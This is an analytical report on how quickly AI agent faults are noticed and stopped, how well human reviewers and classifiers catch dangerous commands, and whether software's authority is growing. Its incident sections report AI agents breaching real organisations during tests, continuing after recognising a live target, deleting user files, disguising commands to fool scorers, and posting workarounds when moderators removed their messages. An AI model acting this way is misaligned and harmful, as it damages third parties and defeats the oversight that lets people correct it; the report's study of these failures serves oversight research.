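OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which then took five days to shut the portal down.

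The agent had probably finished long before anyone learned of it, since OpenAI found no sign that it had kept its access. But the opening lasted 88 days, and another agent or a criminal could have used it. For a short act like this one, it seems best to measure the time until somebody prevents a repeat.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

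Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that six of 141,006 test runs had led to incidents at three real organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic took at least 11 weeks to notice it.

bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. That was probably the fastest stop of the three, but a company can't rely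 on models to stop themselves if another model in the same kind of test continues.

### The documented cases

| Case | Fault began | Someone noticed | Halt | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 2:32 p.m., when the sale began | An automatic safeguard, at 2:45:28 p.m. | A five-second pause at once | Over 20,000 trades at extreme prices, later cancelled |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | Staff, soon after the opening | After about 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
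| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Internet access on 8 July, break-in from 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19–20 July | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July | Theft of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare, 2026 | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Portal offline on 15 September | Access to statistics and internal file names; no sign of access to patient records |
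| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, in late July | All cyber tests suspended on 23 July | Access to live data at one organisation; malicious package on 15 systems |
| GPT-5.6 deletions, 2026 | No time given | The affected developers | No time given | Loss of files and entire databases |

In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, people took much longer to notice the fault than to stop it, so a better kill switch would have made almost no difference. Anthropic suspended its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. Faults in ordinary software can also go unnoticed for a long time. In November 2025, a mistake during a software migration at OpenAI caused the loss of some customers' audit logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer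 and opened an incident on 19 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

The longest delays came where nobody expected the system to be able to act. Knight knew that its router could trade, and its staff were watching the market. Anthropic had given its models a fictional target, so it had less reason to look for victims. Knight may also have reacted faster because it was losing its own money, which is hard to overlook, while the agents' breaches cost their developers nothing at first and left few visible signs for the victims. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases hadn't detected anything, according to PBS News. The cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

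Agents can also make themselves harder to notice. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it ran. The disguises were small and meant to fool the test's scorer, but security teams rely on the same kind of records.

Noticing a fault does little good if the people who notice it can't stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that AI agents were using as a message board, and that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. The moderators, much like the people who received Robodebt notices, could see the problem but couldn't stop it. The activity ended abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who uncovered the activity took this as a sign that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

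The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, relays complaints from several developers that the model deleted files and working databases without permission. It is thin evidence about any one case. The time to stop hardly matters for such deletions, because a single command can delete a database in seconds, before even an attentive user can react. The useful protections are a permission prompt before the command and a backup that the agent can't reach.

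### The faults that nobody reports

The table gives a poor idea of the typical time to stop, because companies rarely publish faults they catch immediately. Suppose a company has 100 faults. Automatic checks stop 95 of them within a minute, and the other five run for 60 days. If the company publishes only those five, readers will see a median of 60 days, when the median for all 100 is under a minute.

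The Medicare and Anthropic cases have a further bias, since both came from searches of old records, which are bound to turn up faults that people missed at the time. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That compares with 83 days for Medicare, but the faster response is a single case, and OpenAI was by then under intense scrutiny.

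The table is also biased in the other direction because it can't include faults that nobody has found yet, and these may include the longest-running of all. OpenAI's review of its agents' tests, for example, goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Mandatory reporting would help with the faults that companies know about. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If each report had to state when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when someone decided to act and when it ended, researchers could compare a hundred cases instead of a handful. Reports should also include faults caught quickly and the number of runs examined. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is informative because it includes the total.

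Existing reporting deadlines do less to help companies notice faults sooner. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the reports go to the authorities, not the public. A five-day rule in Australia that also required notifying the victim would have brought the Medicare warning forward from 10 September to 17 August at the latest, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

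If a deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of a fault, the company can benefit from not looking. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a critical report from them might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI says it would welcome the requirement. A law could also require companies to check a sample of their agents' runs every week. That would limit how long a common fault could go unnoticed, as the accountant's weekly check did for the refund program, but a fault that occurs in only one of 23,500 runs could still go undetected for months.

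## Whether a person who approves nearly everything is in control

A person who has to approve each act can stop a fault before it does any damage, which no alarm or kill switch can do, but only by refusing. Many laws and company policies count a decision as human once somebody has signed it off, while critics count it as human only if the review would have caught an error. Ben Daniel (2026) sides with the critics in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike "tells us remarkably little" about who is being killed or why.

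The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a person is in control. A registrar who approves 999 of every 1,000 marriage applications may be checking each one carefully, since nearly all couples are free to marry, or may not be reading them at all. The simplest way to find out is to slip in a few applications from people who are already married.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed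 text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", a setting in which an AI model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and sorts them into safe and dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| Commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
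|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the number of commands that only the classifier blocked (800), the number that only the testers blocked (6) and the overall totals. The other figures here are calculated from these. If the testers had reviewed whatever the classifier allowed, they would have blocked only six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. At their usual rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If the testers could instead have overruled the classifier, and had paid no more attention to its warnings than to the prompts, only the 137 commands that both blocked would have stayed blocked, which is 13 percent, about the same as with no classifier.

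Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic's account doesn't rule out that the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and a developer who knows a project well would more easily notice a command that didn't belong there. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The catch rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6 percent, though it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

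Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, alongside the claim that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes. The classifier probably didn't achieve its high catch rate by blocking actions indiscriminately, since *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The evidence would be much stronger if an outside group repeated the study with commands it chose itself.

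Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

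In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be true, but people could approve 97 percent of prompts and still catch almost any share of the dangerous commands. If 1,000 prompts include two dangerous commands, a perfect reviewer refuses only those two and approves 99.8 percent. A reviewer who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves everything else has an approval rate of 97 percent but catches neither dangerous command.

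The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which shows that they are willing to refuse when they have an opinion. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt may contain a single line of code that is hard to judge without knowing its purpose. The rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often users catch problems either, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer to do the job differently.

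One remedy is to ask the person for approval less often. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that review is useless without the power to intervene, but that users shouldn't have to monitor AI in detail or correct it routinely. Users who trust the AI too little waste effort, while those who trust it too much let serious errors through. By this reasoning, a developer who answers five important questions a day may have more control than one who answers 200.

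### Decisions that take seconds

Outside laboratories, researchers can rarely plant a bad case to see whether a reviewer catches it, so journalists have often relied on how long each review takes. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the diagnosis wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

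Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed the signatures. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system, PXDX, to pay for certain routine screenings faster. Two Cigna members later sued the company over PXDX, according to The Hospitalist.

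If the former employees are right, the doctors had only the algorithm's output and couldn't have told a correct denial from a wrong one even if they had spent an hour on each claim instead of 1.2 seconds. In that case, the people who wrote the list were making the decisions. That might be acceptable if the list were always right, and the executive who developed the system said it identified claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. But Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had correctly found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and another Cigna doctor rejected his appeal. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

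The best-known case concerns Israeli air strikes in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Common Dreams quotes the same officer as saying that the human reviewer contributed "zero added value" beyond a formal sign-off. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were errors.

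By these figures, the system marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Confirming that a target is male would catch an error only if the target turned out to be a woman. It would never reveal that a man had been wrongly marked, whether the check took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), a similar claim about Habsora, a system that suggests objects to attack, appeared in a public explanation from June 2024, which added that an authorised officer must approve each one.

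The military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so the two accounts partly concern different things. An army can require independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. But the officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify their claims. The 10 percent error rate also comes from them, not from an outside audit. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully assess the reports unless the military gives access to its systems.

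Ben Daniel also objects that the laws of war are applied to one attack at a time, while software can supply thousands of targets. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. Better review of each target wouldn't answer this objection, because an officer who assesses a single strike carefully still has no say over the total number of strikes.

### Experts who look at the evidence

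Haste and missing information explain some of these failures, but people also defer to software when they have the time and evidence to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a controlled experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

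The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then right only 46 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when it was correct. The sample was small, and a reader who picks the wrong category doesn't necessarily miss a cancer. Still, these were specialists doing their own job, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from testers clicking through prompts.

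A hospital could ask its radiologists to record their own assessment before they see the software's. That would protect them from its influence but also give up most of the time it saves. Many organisations buy such software to save time, so they have a reason to prefer the weaker form of review, in which the reviewer sees the software's assessment first.

### Correcting for the catch rate

A measure of authority that treats every approved act as a human decision gives reviewers too much credit. The correction needs two numbers. Let *r* be the share of harmful acts that reach a reviewer, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. Out of 1,000 harmful acts, 1,000 × *r* reach the reviewer, who blocks 1,000 × *r* × *c* of them. If nobody else stops the rest, then:

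share of harmful acts that get through = 1 − *r* × *c*

| Arrangement | *r* | *c* | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers see every command | 100% | 13.6% | 86% |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Testers' catch rate, with a quarter of sessions unprompted | 75% | 13.6% | 90% |
| A perfect reviewer sees one harmful act in ten | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Classifier sees every command | 100% | 89% | 11% |
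| Classifier sees nine harmful acts in ten | 90% | 89% | 20% |

The third row uses Anthropic's finding that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and assumes that harmful acts are equally common in all sessions. The fourth row gives the same result for a different reason, so a company with excellent reviewers may let through the same share of harm as one that reviews nearly everything.

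The formula also applies to appeals. A Cigna document estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If wrongly denied patients appeal at the same rate and every appeal succeeds, 95 percent of the wrong denials still stand.

*r* is the share of harmful acts that people review. If a firm has people review only the riskiest 5 percent of its agent's actions, they might see 80 percent of the harmful ones, and *r* would be 80 percent. If the firm picked the 5 percent at random, *r* would be 5 percent. The refund program in the first section sent claims to a clerk based on their size, so its *r* was high for large frauds and zero for small ones, even if there were many of them.

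Auto mode has gaps of this kind by design. The classifier does not check file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project, because reads and searches change nothing and users can normally undo edits. This seems sensible, but a harmful edit inside the project counts as an act that nobody reviewed.

The classifier's miss rate also varies with the type of harm. In tests described in Anthropic's engineering post, it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and in tests with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

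For most human reviewers, *c* is unknown. Neither Cigna nor the Israeli military has published a value for it, and review times aren't enough to calculate it. An organisation that wants credit for human oversight could measure *c* as the registrar's employer might, by planting known errors and recording the share its reviewers catch, and then publish the result.

### What European law counts as a human decision

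Under European data protection law, whether a decision is legal can depend on how much a human was involved in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the EU's top court interpreted it in 2023, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* lists the exceptions: a contract that requires the decision, a law that authorises it, or the person's explicit consent.

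The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee click "approve" on every refusal. A body of EU data protection regulators, the Article 29 Working Party, tried to close it in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Privacy International (2017) quotes the draft as saying that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

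The guidelines come close to the critics' position, although they specify the conditions for a good review and not its results. The radiologists in the mammogram study had the competence, the authority and the images, and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. The batch approvals that Cigna's former doctors described would not meet those conditions, because the doctors didn't see the data.

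SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains.

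According to the law firm TLT, the court relied on the finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated the score and the bank couldn't explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

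This test uses the approval rate, which is a poor guide to whether a review works. A bank might investigate every low score thoroughly, find nearly all of them justified, and refuse almost every low-scoring applicant. Its employees would be in control by the catch-rate standard, but the score could still count as the decision. A bank that overruled scores at random would look more independent while making worse decisions.

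For a court, though, the approval rate has a large advantage, because it is in the bank's records. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which refusals were wrong, which is hard to establish because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The court also had a different question to answer, which was which company owed OQ an explanation, and for that it makes sense to look at where the outcome was effectively settled. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

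### Replacing a weak reviewer with a better classifier

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Software now approves many actions that used to wait for a person, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that gives software more authority.

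Replacing a user's approvals with a classifier increases the agent's delegated authority by definition, because the agent may now do more without asking. The user no longer approves each of those actions and can at most monitor them and intervene. Reading prompts also kept users roughly informed of what the agent was doing, though experienced users who approve more automatically also interrupt more. If the classifier has a blind spot, the same trick could work on every user at once. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that as developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

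The opposite view is that people who approved nearly everything had little control to begin with. If they blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the agent already had nearly all of this authority, even though the prompts made it look otherwise. The classifier reduces the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86 to 11 percent, so the agent can do less harm than before. In the quarter of sessions that started without prompts, the classifier did not replace any human approval.

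Each answer is right about a different part of the system. The agent has less freedom to do damage, but software as a whole, including the classifier, decides more. Calling this "no change in authority" because the human review was poor would make the term useless, since a company could then hand any decision to software without it counting as a change, provided its reviewers had already stopped paying attention. It is better to record that authority has increased and, separately, that harm has probably fallen, as with a robotaxi fleet that drives more miles with fewer deaths.

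Whether it is a good trade to replace a person's approvals with a classifier depends on how carefully that person reviews actions. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user may ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude then tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to guess whether the user meant to allow that, which the user would already know.

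## Whether the authority given to software is growing

*Max Autonomy* asked readers to estimate the trend in software's autonomy as well as its maximum. Most people who follow AI would probably guess that autonomy is rising, and Anthropic's change to auto mode in August 2026 is an obvious example. But many of the figures people cite as evidence measure software's capability or its number of users, and both can increase while its authority stays the same.

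### How to build a series

Measuring whether software's authority is growing requires a fixed set of tasks, such as refunding a purchase, changing a company's code and renewing a prescription. Each year, researchers would ask how often software does each task without a person deciding on the particular case. Price statisticians likewise price the same basket of goods each year. Families change what they buy, so comparing their spending wouldn't show whether food is getting more expensive.

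The definition has to stay fixed too. Suppose a company counts a code change as human-approved in 2025 only if an engineer has read it, but in 2026 counts any change for which an engineer has clicked "approve". The share of changes counted as human-approved could stay level while software took over most of the decisions.

A fixed basket misses work that nobody did before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in April the company's model Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the work probably wouldn't have been done without Claude. Software now makes more decisions as a result, even though it took none over from a person. The basket could be kept current with the method statisticians use for new products, which is to update it now and then and link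 the old index to the new one through a period that both cover.

Peak, total and share need separate series because they can move in different directions. For example, Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5 percent of all public commits there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If everyone's commits doubled, Claude Code's total would rise to 5.2 million and its share would stay at 4.5 percent. Neither number measures the peak, because one agent may be able to change a bank's payment software while thousands of others correct spelling.

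Averages are the most likely to mislead, because the mix of users changes. Suppose a coding agent has 100 professional developers and 100 hobbyists as users, all equally active. The table gives the percentage of actions each group lets the agent take without asking.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 100 users, 60% | 100 users, 70% |
| Hobbyists | 100 users, 20% | 300 users, 30% |
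| Average | 40% | 40% |
| Average with January's mix of users | 40% | 50% |

An average can stay flat even when every user gives software more authority. In a hypothetical case, every user lets their agent take a larger share of its actions without approval in July than in January, by ten percentage points, but the average stays at 40 percent because many hobbyists, who grant less, have joined. Applying July's percentages to January's mix of users shows the increase. The total also shows it. If each agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the number of users grows from 200 to 400, the number of daily actions taken without approval doubles from 80,000 to 160,000. The median length of a Claude Code turn, which barely changed over several months, may hide a similar shift.

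A change in the mix of uses can also make authority appear to grow when it has not. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of businesses' use of Claude through its API as automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working on it with the model. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the figure was about 50 percent. If the API grew from a tenth of all use to half, the combined figure would rise from about 53 to 64 percent without any user changing their habits.

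According to Anthropic, automation had overtaken collaborative use on Claude.ai by the September report, but collaborative use was ahead again by November 2025. The company had released better models during the year, so people don't automatically hand over more whenever software improves.

### The tools that agents get

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, probably has the best time series from outside the AI companies. It covers servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar and another that adds appointments.

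Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed entries that weren't servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81 percent of the time.

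To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly downloads from two large libraries of software packages. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of estimated use, and from 21 to 71 percent among tools from registered companies. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Permission to use one of these tools covers a very large set of acts.

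Total server downloads grew even faster, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of tools that only read or analyse must also have grown greatly, although their share fell.

Download counts do not measure how often servers are called, however. One developer may install a server and never use it, while another may install it once and let an agent call it 10,000 times. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for each job may download the same server every time. The data also omit servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections in chat apps. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use routinely.

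Each download also counts once for every tool on the server. Suppose an email server has two tools that read messages and six that send, move or delete them. A hundred downloads would count as 200 uses of perception tools and 600 uses of action tools, even if every agent only read the mail. Stein also recorded each server's tools on a single date, so the series shows people switching to different servers but can't show an existing server gaining tools.

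The rise looks steeper because the series starts in November 2024, when MCP was new and had only a few early servers. The increase is too large and lasted too long for that to explain all of it, but a series starting in mid-2025 would be more useful for predicting future growth.

Stein's study measures one part of delegated authority, the actions that an agent's tools allow it to take. It does not measure the agent's autonomy, which Stein notes depends on how someone configures it. Stein cites a survey of people who build agents, in which 68 percent typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

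Payment tools can spread faster than the authority to spend money, because a developer can publish a tool in an afternoon but someone else has to fund the wallet. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But monthly spending through x402, the payment protocol for software, fell by more than three-quarters between November 2025 and May 2026.

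Stein's method may also stop working if agents start to write their own tools whenever they need one, because it counts only published tools. In February 2026, 62 percent of new servers showed signs that an AI agent had helped to write them, compared with 6 percent in January 2025.

### What Claude Code's users allow

Permission settings measure authority more directly, because they determine which actions need a person's approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate it would reach 100 percent by mid-2027, so the growth will have to slow.

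A rule can be narrow, such as one that lets the agent list the files in a folder. But 5 percent of users let the agent run any command, and another 43 percent let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is hardly narrower because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. If both percentages are shares of all users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who had written a rule had allowed nearly anything.

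The share of users who have ever switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands is less suitable for tracking change over time. It had reached 62 percent by June, but it includes anyone who did so once in March, even if they changed their mind the next day. It can therefore fall only when such users leave or new users join who haven't done either. The share of sessions that start with the prompts off would be a better measure because it would also fall if users turned the prompts back on, but the announcement gives only one figure for it, the 25 percent in the previous section.

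Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August, which makes the series harder to continue. In this mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs, because such a rule would let commands bypass the classifier. The new default therefore gives the agent more authority if the user used to approve every command, but less if the user had allowed every Python program. The old rules stay in the settings files, so a count in September would have shown almost no change.

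Auto mode also has limits that the old prompts lacked. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic collected these figures itself to support the new default, but they are counts of settings, which leave less room for judgement than ratings of an agent's performance. They are good evidence that Claude Code's users were granting more authority in mid-2026, but weak evidence about other products.

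### Research agents at OpenAI

AI companies give agents a great deal of work on their next models, and two of them have begun to publish series about it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

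According to an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company had until then used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. The analysis excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

These success rates mainly measure capability. An agent can finish a task alone without permission to do anything new, and the researcher may check the result before using it. A rising rate is a reason to delegate more, but it doesn't show that people are delegating more.

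Even as a measure of capability, the series could be distorted by changes in the mix of tasks. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from a fifth of the tasks in March to three-fifths in October, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI could remove this effect by publishing October's results with March's mix of tasks.

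The amount of work agents do is a closer measure of their authority. Infobae reports that in October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, or nearly two agents working around the clock for each researcher. No researcher can watch all of that work, although a person may still review the results.

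Spending on agents grew fastest among the heaviest users. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, up 62 percent from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure more than doubled, from $11,000 to $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Tracking only the median would therefore miss much of the increase. Spending is a rough guide to how much the agents do, because it can also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

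Authority over what to research seems to have changed much less. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI wrote that people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights.

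### Anthropic's automation index

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

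This index mixes capability with authority, because Claude reaches AL4 only if it can do most of the task and someone lets it proceed without close direction. The word "leads" also overstates Claude's role, since a person still chooses the task and supervises the work.

The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate the change, because the index counts tasks in which Claude's share of the work passes a threshold. Suppose "most of a task" means 75 percent, and Claude did 70 percent of each task in February and 80 percent in August. The index would have gone from zero to 100 percent, although Claude's share grew by only a seventh.

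Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so it could rise if employees wrote more about their use of Claude, even if the work itself didn't change. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its data so that they can monitor such figures.

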